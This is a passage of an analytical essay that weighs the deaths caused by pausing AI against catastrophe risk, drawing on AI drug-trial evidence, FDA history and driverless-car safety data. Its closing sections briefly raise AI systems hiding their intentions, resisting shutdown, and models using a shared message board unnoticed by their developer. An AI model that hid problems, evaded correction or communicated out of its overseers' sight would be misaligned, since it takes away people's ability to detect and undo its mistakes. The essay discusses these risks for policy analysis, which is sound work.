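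All four measures also rank people by how they would fare without superintelligence. A catastrophic launch would change the ranking, because a child it killed at five would have had one of the shortest lives. Someone who gives priority to the people who end up worst off, rather than to those who start out worst off, would give these children extra weight, and might therefore want a longer delay than someone who gave nobody priority.

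Concern for other people changes little. Bostrom expects family ties to cancel out, and he can't tell whether friendship favours speed or delay, since the very old have outlived many of their friends and the very young have yet to make them. Giving priority to the old does add a small correction in favour of waiting, because if their interests count for more, so do their wishes for their grandchildren, who are young enough to wait.

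### The dying patient and the healthy child

Prioritarians still add up benefits across people, after giving some of them extra weight. T. M. Scanlon holds instead that we must be able to justify a principle to each person it affects, which means comparing individual complaints one at a time. In one of his examples, a technician, Jones, is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his, so we should free him however many people are watching.

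Applying this test to a pause means comparing a 60-year-old patient who would live another 20 years with a cure and a healthy five-year-old who would otherwise live to 80. If the pause delays the cure past the patient's death, he loses 20 years. If the pause also removes one percentage point of catastrophe risk, the child's expected loss without it is nine months, or 1% of 75 years. By this measure, the patient has a much stronger complaint. The pause would have to remove about 27 percentage points of risk for the child's complaint to match his.

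The patient's complaint is weaker if the cure might have failed or arrived too late anyway. If it had only a one in ten chance of saving him, he loses two expected years, and the figure falls to just under three points.

We could instead compare the complaints people would have if the worst happened. A child who died in a catastrophe would have lost 75 years of life, and the patient 20, so the child's complaint would be stronger, however unlikely the catastrophe had been. But ignoring probability like this would rule out almost everything people do, since even running a school bus might kill a child.

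If we add the complaints together, the pause has to remove much less risk to break even. With 8.2 billion people who have about 40 years left on average, one percentage point of risk amounts to an expected loss of 3.3 billion years of life. A five-year wait for a cancer cure would lose a billion. The pause would therefore break even if it removed about 0.3 points of risk, compared with 27 when we weigh one patient's complaint against one child's. If the pause held up a cure for every cause of death, and each person who died would have gained 20 years, it would have to remove about two points.

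The case of Jones suggests that we should not add up complaints that are much less serious than the one they compete with. Many philosophers who agree about Jones would still save five lives rather than one, because the complaints on each side are equally serious. On this middle view, the complaints of millions of people who dislike what AI is doing to their jobs might not outweigh that of one dying patient, but the complaints of people at risk of dying in a catastrophe could.

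It is less clear whether a 1% chance of death is serious enough to weigh against a nearly certain one. If 8.2 billion people each ran a separate 1% risk, about 82 million of them would die. With a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe, there is instead a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does. Most pauses would therefore prevent no catastrophe, and the families of patients who died during them could ask what the deaths were for. But before the pause, each person still faced a 1% chance of dying, the same as if the risks had been separate.

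Most people also don't know whether a pause will help or harm them. For a healthy person with 40 years left, removing one percentage point of risk adds about five months to life expectancy, while a five-year wait for a cancer cure subtracts six weeks on average, so the pause is in their interest. The people with a strong complaint are those who are already ill, or so old that they can expect to die before the cure arrives.

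### If the pause never ends

The healthy child loses little from a delay because the pause will end while she is still young. If it never ended, everyone would lose the benefits, including her. In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive would then live another 40 years instead of 1,400, so a permanent pause would be 97% as bad for them as extinction. A pause that removed one percentage point of extinction risk but had a 1% chance of becoming permanent would gain them almost nothing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same pause would be clearly worthwhile, because a permanent pause would be only a third as bad for them as extinction.

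The worry that slowing AI could mean never getting its benefits is an old one. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists objections its author has heard, including the question of whether we should never build powerful AI and "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun".

In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments might ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary pause. Germany, for example, suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor. Governments might also regulate AI so strictly that hardly anyone could build it, which Barnett thinks is roughly what happened to American nuclear power.

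He also listed moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the 1974 pause in combining DNA from different organisms. He expected AI to be different because developers can't prove a system safe if it might be hiding its intentions. A longer pause could also lead to a larger sudden jump in capability when it ended, which would make ending it more frightening.

Barnett didn't consider a permanent pause particularly plausible. As AI became cheaper to train, he argued, more people would be able to break the ban, and a country that did so could become immensely rich. He noted that governments can't even eliminate tax havens, and thought it would plausibly take a global police state to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. But even a temporary pause can make some people miss the benefits entirely, since most people over 60 would die before a 30-year pause ended.

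Bostrom describes how people might put off a launch indefinitely without ever deciding to, like someone who means to go swimming but stands at the edge of the cold water and keeps thinking "not yet". At any given time, the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference would have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it if a single dominant actor or an international body controls the date.

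Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, raises the more practical problem that countries could agree to halt AI development more easily than they could agree on when to resume it. To approve a new system, they would have to evaluate it together, which could mean sharing algorithms and other secrets with rivals. He also doubts that a halt would last long, because algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than computing power. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, still favours trying hard to build the ability to slow AI down, even though a delay would mean lost benefits for people now alive.

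### Whether anyone would start again

The most recent version of the fear concerns money more than law. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a LessWrong essay, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. wolajacy attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. On this account, a pause would scare investors away and probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of scarce funding, during which only the chips would keep improving.

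Investors might well be scared off, but even on this account progress would continue more slowly. Barnett noted that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a training run would cost between a tenth and a thirtieth as much after ten years, so developers would need far less investment to resume. wolajacy also leaves out better algorithms, which would reduce the cost further. An AI winter could still last long enough for many people to miss the benefits, but that is much weaker than the claim that nobody would ever build superintelligence.

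Twenty days before that essay appeared, Katja Grace had argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that there was little risk of AI development not restarting for an extremely long time. She compared people who worry about this to someone who is on fire but doesn't want anyone to put the fire out, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she argued, people won't forget about it. She also thought it strange to make huge sacrifices now to keep the decision away from future people, as if they would be less capable of making it.

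Grace is probably right that people would remember, but Germans remembered nuclear power and still closed their reactors. Barnett fears that laws, habits and interests built up during a pause would keep it going after the reasons for it had gone. Grace's point about future people is a better answer, because they could repeal a ban that no longer made sense. It is less reassuring to today's patients, who would be dead by then.

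How much this matters depends on the kind of pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends one in which a single company stops training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if others don't follow. Such a pause would be unlikely to become permanent by accident, since training restarts unless other companies join. Irving was replying to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which also describes a more ambitious plan for a global pause that would ideally last decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on enhancing human intelligence, or governments would "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Even if that plan went as intended, many people now over 50 would lose whatever superintelligence could have done for them.

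## How many lives faster AI would save

Bostrom's figures put deaths at roughly 62 million a year, which is the most lives that slowing AI by a year could lose. The loss would be that high only if AI went on to prevent every death and the slowdown delayed every cure by a full year.

Let f be the fraction of a year's deaths that AI would prevent by arriving a year earlier. The earlier calculation using Barnett's method in effect set f at 1. If f is 0.1, a year's delay leads to about six million more deaths, and a much smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify it.

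Two quantities determine f. One is s, the share of deaths that AI-driven medicine would eventually prevent, counting only patients it would reach and whom ordinary research would not have saved by then anyway. The other is d, the number of years by which slowing AI for one year would hold up the treatments. Then

f = s × d

If AI would eventually prevent 40% of deaths, and a one-year pause delayed the treatments by six months, f would be 0.2, or about 12 million deaths. A death counts as prevented even if the patient dies of something else two years later, so f measures deaths rather than years of life.

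### Slow treatments and late ones

Slowing AI would lead to just as many extra deaths if new treatments take years to reach patients as if they reach everyone at once. Suppose AI-designed drugs would eventually prevent 20% of deaths and would spread steadily over five years, preventing 4% of deaths in the first year, 8% in the second and so on. If they arrive a year late, the share of deaths they prevent is four percentage points lower in each of those five years, which adds up to 20% of one year's deaths. If the drugs reached everyone at once, a year's delay would lead to the same number of extra deaths, but all of them would happen in the first year.

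Clinical trials work the same way. A drug that takes eight years to test will still reach patients a year late if chemists find it a year late. Testing makes a delay less harmful only where it limits how many drugs get through. If hospitals and investors can test 100 drugs a year and already have 300 waiting, another year of AI research lengthens the queue without saving anyone. A delay also does less harm where treatments would have had to wait for data or factories anyway. So f depends largely on whether medicine is short of ideas or of the means to test and deliver them.

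### Amodei's forecast

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that biology is short of ideas. He forecast that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks people should see it as a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments, rather than as a tool for analysing data.

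Amodei thinks that biology produces perhaps one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or a way of editing genes, and that together these arguably drive more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make several, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that they could do so 100 times as fast, because experiments on cells and animals take time however clever the experimenter is.

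He expects this to bring treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, a way to prevent Alzheimer's and a lifespan of about 150 years. If he is right, s is close to 1. But his prediction that cancer deaths could fall by 95% looks high even by his own figures. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades. Another 50 to 100 years at that rate would cut them by 64% to 87%, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which AI can't speed up through laboratory research. Even a 64% cut would save more than six million people a year.

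Amodei argues that trials are slow because most drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks testing a really effective drug could take about a year from start to finish.

According to Fortune (2025), the cure rate for the illness that killed Dario Amodei's father in 2006 rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. Each year without the better treatment meant about 45 more deaths for every 100 patients with the illness.

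By August 2026 Amodei was more critical of what the industry had achieved. He wrote in a post that saying AI will cure cancer is "more a cliche than it is inspiring" (quoted in Willison 2026). He also admitted that AI firms "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash*, 2026). He wasn't withdrawing the forecast, since his five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives.

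### What cleverer research can't hurry

Early in 2026 Amodei repeated in an interview that trials might eventually take one year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that Amodei was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that rate. But doctors will still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait to see what happens.

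Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many women after menopause. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone in much the same way, so researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will work. About 84% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, which suggests that medicine is not mainly short of good candidates. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

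Treatments for ageing would be even harder to test, since proving that a drug lengthens life could mean following people for decades. Amodei hopes that researchers will find biological markers that show much sooner whether such a drug is working. Teslo also wants more of these markers, but qualifying bone density as one for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. She blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process rather than the science. This is a problem for Bostrom's models, because their 1,400-year lifespans depend on the treatments that would take longest to test.

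Some of the obstacles arise in the laboratory, well before any trial. Human cells divide about once a day, and copying a piece of DNA and putting it into a cell, a routine job, takes up to a week. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. He thinks AI models of the cell will need far better data, which means faster experiments. But he suggests ways to speed experiments up, such as replacing the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one from a salt marsh that divides in under ten. A virtual biologist might find many more such methods, so not all of McCarty's obstacles are evidence against Amodei's view.

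Bostrom agrees with the sceptics about the near term, although he often favours an early launch. He thinks AI just short of general intelligence is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach enough people to matter.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Drugs go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 checks this in many more patients. AI has clearly helped with Phase 1. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies recently passed this phase, well above the rate for similar companies that didn't use AI. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI-enabled drugs have finished Phase 3 to compare.

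Santoro (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis with a similar pattern. In a sample of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, 80% to 90% passed Phase 1, against a historical norm of about half, but only the usual 40% or so passed Phase 2. He explains that a drug can fail because the molecule is bad or because it acts on the wrong target in the body. Designing a molecule is a chemistry problem with known rules and plenty of data. AI has so far helped much less with choosing the right target, which requires an understanding of the disease that researchers often lack.

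The consultants estimate that AI roughly doubles a drug's overall chance of reaching the market, from between 5% and 10% to between 9% and 18%. The industry launched 79 new drugs in 2025, and it might have launched about 150 if every drug candidate had had the same advantage. That would be a great achievement, but far less than ten times the usual rate of progress. Roland also reports that drug development overall got slower in 2025, matching the longest timelines of the past decade, partly because companies took longer to enrol patients.

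The most promising drug is probably rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. It had a candidate in about 18 months, instead of the usual three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in 12 weeks for those on the highest dose and fell by 20 for those on a placebo. Phase 3 began in September 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) puts the main results in October 2029, so this trial will take about twice as long as the search for the drug did.

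As of October, American regulators had not approved any drug that AI discovered. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that they expect to decide on in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). It won't do much to reduce f's ceiling, since psoriasis rarely kills anyone. A research chief at the company that discovered it has also said he wouldn't call it the first AI-approved drug. Some AI-discovered drugs have failed, including a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026).

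All of this is better evidence about the AI of several years ago than about today's AI. Researchers identified zasocitinib in 2020. Transformer, a publication about AI, makes the same point against enthusiasts who credit AI with a cancer vaccine whose first trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If those trials can't show what modern AI has achieved, they can't show what it will fail to achieve either. However, the wait for patients and results would be the same even for a drug designed by a much better system.

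### Remedies that exist but don't arrive

Measles is one of many diseases that kill people whom doctors already know how to save. In 2018 a commission of The Lancet, a medical journal, estimated that more than eight million people a year in poor and middle-income countries die of conditions that their health systems should be able to treat. That is about 13% of all deaths. Smoking kills roughly another seven million people a year, and most of those deaths could have been prevented without a new discovery.

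Some of these deaths should still be counted in s, however, because a new treatment can be easier to deliver than an old one. Amodei's example is malaria, which now has to be treated each time someone catches it, whereas a single-dose vaccine would require only one visit. He also thinks AI could improve the planning of health campaigns, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

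He is less confident about this than about the science, and rightly so. Average income in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year, compared with $75,000 in the United States, and he names corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments as further obstacles. A clinic with no nurse or working refrigerator can't do much with a better vaccine. If half the benefits never reached the poorest countries, s would be lower, but if they arrived ten years late, s would be the same and the deaths from a delay would come later.

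### Slowing only the most general models

So far f has been based on the assumption that a pause slows every kind of AI. Most proposals target the most capable general models, but much of what AI has done for medicine came from specialised systems. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes how researchers found halicin, a possible antibiotic, with a neural network trained only to predict whether a chemical would kill bacteria. AlphaFold and Insilico's drug-design software are also specialised systems. A pause in training general models would not stop any of them.

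A pause would also not stop scientists from using existing general models. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute are using agents based on Anthropic's Claude to analyse and label data, work that can otherwise make a project take years. Laboratories have had such agents for only a short time, so they probably still have much to gain from them during a pause.

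If medical progress keeps coming from the same sources, a narrow pause that spares specialised tools would leave most of the benefit in place. But Amodei's tenfold speed-up comes from a virtual biologist that can do everything a human biologist can, not from better versions of AlphaFold. Such a system is about as general as AI could be, and Barnett has the same kind in mind when he predicts large medical gains. A narrow pause is therefore less reassuring to people who expect more from AI.

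### Richer people live longer

AI could also save lives by making people richer. The economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated in 1996 that when incomes in a developing country rise by 10%, deaths of infants and young children eventually fall by 2% to 4%.

Amodei's "dream scenario" is that powerful AI raises growth in the developing world to 20% a year. If growth would otherwise be 5%, delaying the boom by a year would leave incomes about an eighth lower than they would have been. The middle of Pritchett and Summers's range for the effect of income on child mortality implies about 4% more child deaths. Nearly five million children under five die each year, so the delay would lead to about 200,000 additional deaths in the first year. Over a ten-year boom, the total would be about 1.5 million, allowing for the fall in child deaths during that time.

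That is a terrible number of children, but it adds only about 0.025 to f, even in a scenario that Amodei says won't happen by default. AI-driven medicine would have saved some of them anyway. In rich countries, extra income prevents far fewer deaths. Growth matters for many reasons, but most of the lives at stake in a delay depend on medicine.

### Low, middle and high values

Nobody has measured s or d, so any value of f is a rough judgement. The last column of the table is for a pause that slows only the most general models. The assumed share of the benefit that comes from those models is a quarter in the low case, half in the middle case and nine-tenths in the high case.

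| Value of f | Deaths AI would eventually prevent (s) | Delay in treatment per year of slowdown (d) | Deaths from slowing all AI for a year | Deaths from slowing only general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.02 | 10% | 0.2 years | 1.2 million | 0.3 million |
| Middle: 0.15 | 30% | 0.5 years | 9 million | 5 million |
| High: 0.8 | 80% | 1 year | 50 million | 45 million |

In the low case, most of medicine is like osteoporosis. AI produces plenty of good candidate treatments, but companies can't afford to test many more than they do now, and patients still die of treatable diseases. A year's slowdown then delays the few extra treatments by about ten weeks.

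The middle case assumes decades of progress against the biggest killers and no cure for ageing. Cancer, heart disease and stroke kill about 30 million people a year, so preventing 60% of those deaths would make s about 0.3. The case also assumes that trials expand, but not enough to make full use of the new ideas, and that researchers make up half of the lost time by testing drugs they already had.

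The high case assumes Amodei is right. AI prevents nearly all deaths from disease, including those of old age, and some from accidents, and the treatments reach poor countries as well as rich ones. Ordinary research would have taken decades to achieve this. All these gains depend on AI, so a one-year slowdown delays them by a full year.

The trials so far fit the low and middle values better than the high one, but they don't rule out the high one, because nobody has yet tested what a virtual biologist could do. The right value also depends on the length of the pause. During a six-week pause, researchers would have plenty of existing candidates to test, so d might be close to zero. During a ten-year pause they would run out, and d would rise towards 1. If s stayed at 30%, each year of that pause would then lead to nearly 19 million more deaths, twice the middle estimate.

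## What delaying earlier life-saving technologies cost

Nobody can yet count the deaths from slowing AI, but there is better evidence about drugs and driverless cars. Both can save lives but can also kill people, and researchers have estimated what is lost when governments wait for them to become safer.

### The two errors

An official reviewing a new drug can make two kinds of error. She can approve a drug that is useless or harmful (a Type I error in statistics), or she can reject or delay one that works (a Type II error). She could avoid Type I errors by approving nothing.

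The victims of a harmful drug usually know what they took, and they can sue its maker or testify to Congress. But if a man dies of a heart attack that a drug already sold in Europe would have prevented, his death looks like any other heart attack, and his family may never have heard of the drug. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that people who die this way lie in an "invisible graveyard". He argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore has an incentive to be slow, because newspapers report the deaths that follow a bad approval but not those that follow a delay.

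### What the 1962 drug law cost

The most famous Type I error happened in Europe with thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and its maker withdrew it in 1961. It left about 10,000 babies with malformed limbs and other injuries, and many of them died in infancy. The FDA had not approved it, although some American doctors had received it for loosely regulated trials.

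Congress responded in 1962 with a law that gave the FDA control over how companies test drugs. The law also required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and it removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decision. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the market under the older safety rules.

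*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active ingredient between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To test whether the law was responsible, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from the years before it passed, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared after 1962 without the law.

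Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from the fall in the number of effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, or $300–400 million a year according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of him.

Peltzman's model uses only 15 yearly observations and treats the whole shortfall as an effect of the law. His comparison with Britain suggests a somewhat smaller effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of about 54%, whereas his model implied a shortfall of 66% for the later period. He thought the British figures understated the damage, because British firms also dropped drugs that they couldn't afford to test for the American market. Economists who later used Britain as a control found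 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The law probably did a lot of harm to drug development, but something else also made new drugs harder to find.

Peltzman's 1973 paper also measures money rather than deaths. It leaves out drug safety, so it doesn't count any later disaster that better testing prevented as a benefit of the law.

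### Drug lag

By the early 1970s, critics were using the term "drug lag" for the time Americans waited for medicines that Europeans already had. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one of these medicines, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Thousands of Americans may have died because of the FDA's caution, but it also spared Americans those injuries. Other drugs of the same type proved safer, so approving one of them early would have been best, but nobody could be sure in 1970 which ones were safer.

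Drug lag delays a drug's benefits, but if a law makes a drug too expensive to develop, patients may never get them. Peltzman's missing drugs may have included both delayed drugs and drugs that were never developed.

### Faster reviews and Vioxx

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA has worked to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had produced benefits worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years, even under extreme assumptions. On these figures, the benefits of faster review were at least two and a half times the harm. However, the researchers calculated the benefits by converting economic gains into years of life, not by counting patients who survived.

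That year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, which suggests that reviewers sometimes hurried. The safety of faster approval probably depends on whether an agency hires more reviewers or rushes the ones it has.

The painkiller Vioxx shows how harmful a Type I error can be even under modern rules. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month priority review. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, when a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

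Most of these victims were as hard to identify as the victims of delay. Heart attacks are common, so a 65-year-old who had one while taking Vioxx looked like someone who would have had one anyway. Tabarrok's contrast fits thalidomide much better, because its injuries were rare and unmistakable. A slower review might not have caught Vioxx's risk, since the clearest evidence came from trials that finished after its approval. Acting faster on a warning from a trial published in 2000 would probably have saved more people than a slower review.

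### How strict to be about which disease

The FDA normally asks for trial results that a useless drug would have no more than a 2.5% chance of producing by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out what this threshold should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. Leaving aside the patients in the trial itself, whom they also counted, the harm they wanted to minimise has the form

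p × α × C₁ + (1 − p) × β × C₂

Here p is the probability that the drug is useless, α is the chance of approving it if it is useless, and β is the chance of rejecting it if it works. C₁ and C₂ are the harm that each error would do to later patients. In a trial of a given size, a stricter threshold lowers α but raises β. Montazerhodjat and Lo based C₁ and C₂ on national data on the damage each disease does, and assumed that a useless drug would also have side effects.

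The calculated best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, more than ten times as lenient as the standard one. Only about 1% of patients with the most advanced form survive for five years, so missing a good drug harms them far more than trying a useless one. The best threshold was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2%, so the FDA's usual standard is too lenient there. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat later published the approach in an economics journal as *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019). *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) discusses the FDA's recent draft guidance on related statistical methods.

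Waiting also does more harm in an epidemic. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan finds that the accelerated approval of COVID vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Regulators still waited for trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so most of the time saved came from running steps in parallel rather than skipping trials.

### Waiting for the perfect car

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled American road deaths to compare releasing driverless cars early with waiting until they were nearly perfect.

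RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve as they drive more miles, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People trust these cars and adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. The 20-year wait therefore results in 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay.

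According to *The Enemy of Good*, the full report by Kalra and Groves, waiting for cars that were 75% or 90% safer never led to fewer deaths in the long term. At best, it led to a similar number, and only if cars improved quickly without being widely used, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

Early release was almost certain to save more lives in this model, because the model assumed the cars were already safer than human drivers when they went on sale. The result would be much less certain if regulators didn't know whether the first cars were 10% safer or ten times as dangerous. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also worried that one bad crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the right time for release was probably "somewhere in between" the two policies. Her husband had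 co-founded a driverless vehicle company, though RAND states that neither he nor the firms he had worked for influenced the report.

### What the cars have done since

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has the best record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes involving a death or serious injury. Its cars had three, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone.

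These are the company's own calculations, so an independent check matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The main difficulty is that driverless car companies have had to report every scrape, whereas people report only about half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of them to the police.

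Only Waymo published its mileage, so only its crash rate could be calculated. Between 2021 and 2024, its driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% fewer, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little.

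Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the roughly 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. This is little evidence that they prevent deaths, because human drivers would have been involved in only about one fatal crash over that distance. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common than for human drivers, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty and there were fewer people to hurt.

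*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers every company that reports to the federal government, including those that don't publish their mileage, so it can't determine how often driverless cars crash, only what kinds of crashes they have. Compared with human drivers' crashes, a much smaller share involve a single vehicle or a turn across another car's path. In rear-end collisions, the driverless car is usually the one in front. Jang also estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims that found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers.

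Together, these results make it very likely that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The results don't show that other companies' cars are safer too, or that Waymo's would be on snowy roads.

Waymo's safety results also count against one of RAND's assumptions. Its cars became far safer than human drivers without widespread use, which is roughly what Kalra and Groves thought implausible. All of Waymo's driverless miles add up to less than a hundredth of 1% of the about 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Waiting for a very safe car may therefore have led to fewer deaths than Kalra and Groves feared. Keeping such a car off the road now that it exists is much harder to defend.

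Kalra's worry about a backlash was justified. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car owned by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that each crash was enough to shut down a programme. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who leads an association of state road safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

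### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Many medical uses of AI are closely comparable to drugs. A program that reads scans can harm only the patients whose scans it reads, and a hospital can test it against its own doctors and switch it off if it does worse. A regulator who holds back a good program makes the same mistake as an FDA official who holds back a good heart drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo's results suggest that regulators should ask for less proof when patients have no other effective option.

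The comparison is much weaker for AI that might escape human control. Thalidomide and Vioxx were disasters, but each could harm only people who took the drug or whose mothers did. Human extinction would take about 330 billion years of life from people now alive. Even if faster drug reviews saved 310,000 years of life, as in Philipson's higher estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would have cancelled the benefit. Advanced AI might save far more lives than faster drug reviews did, so this doesn't settle whether to slow it. But regulators' success in speeding up drug reviews is poor evidence that they could safely speed up every other technology.

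Regulators could also discover their mistakes and undo them. Merck took five years to withdraw Vioxx, which was far too long, but patients could then stop taking it. Cruise stopped its driverless service within weeks of the crash. But an AI system trying to avoid correction might hide the problem or make itself hard to shut down. OpenAI's models used a shared message board for months before the company noticed, even though they weren't trying to avoid correction.

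The FDA judges dozens of drugs a year, so it can learn from its errors. If it is too strict, drugs reach Europe first, and if it is too lax, companies have to withdraw more of them. With an AI system that could kill everyone, a government can learn only from smaller failures and has to hope that they resemble the fatal one.

Regulators also know much more about the benefits of a drug or a driverless car before they approve it than they would about the benefits of superintelligence. Drug companies submit trial results, and regulators can compare a driverless car's crash rate with that of human drivers. No trial can measure how many lives superintelligence would save, and rough estimates of the deaths from a year's delay range from about one million to 50 million. Anyone applying Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula to superintelligence would have to guess nearly every number in it.

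The comparison with drugs can also mislead about whether officials will be too cautious. Tabarrok thinks drug regulators are too cautious because they get blamed when a bad drug kills people. But no one would be left to blame an official who wrongly allowed an AI system that killed everyone. Fear of blame could still make officials too strict about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, while doing little to make them careful about extinction.

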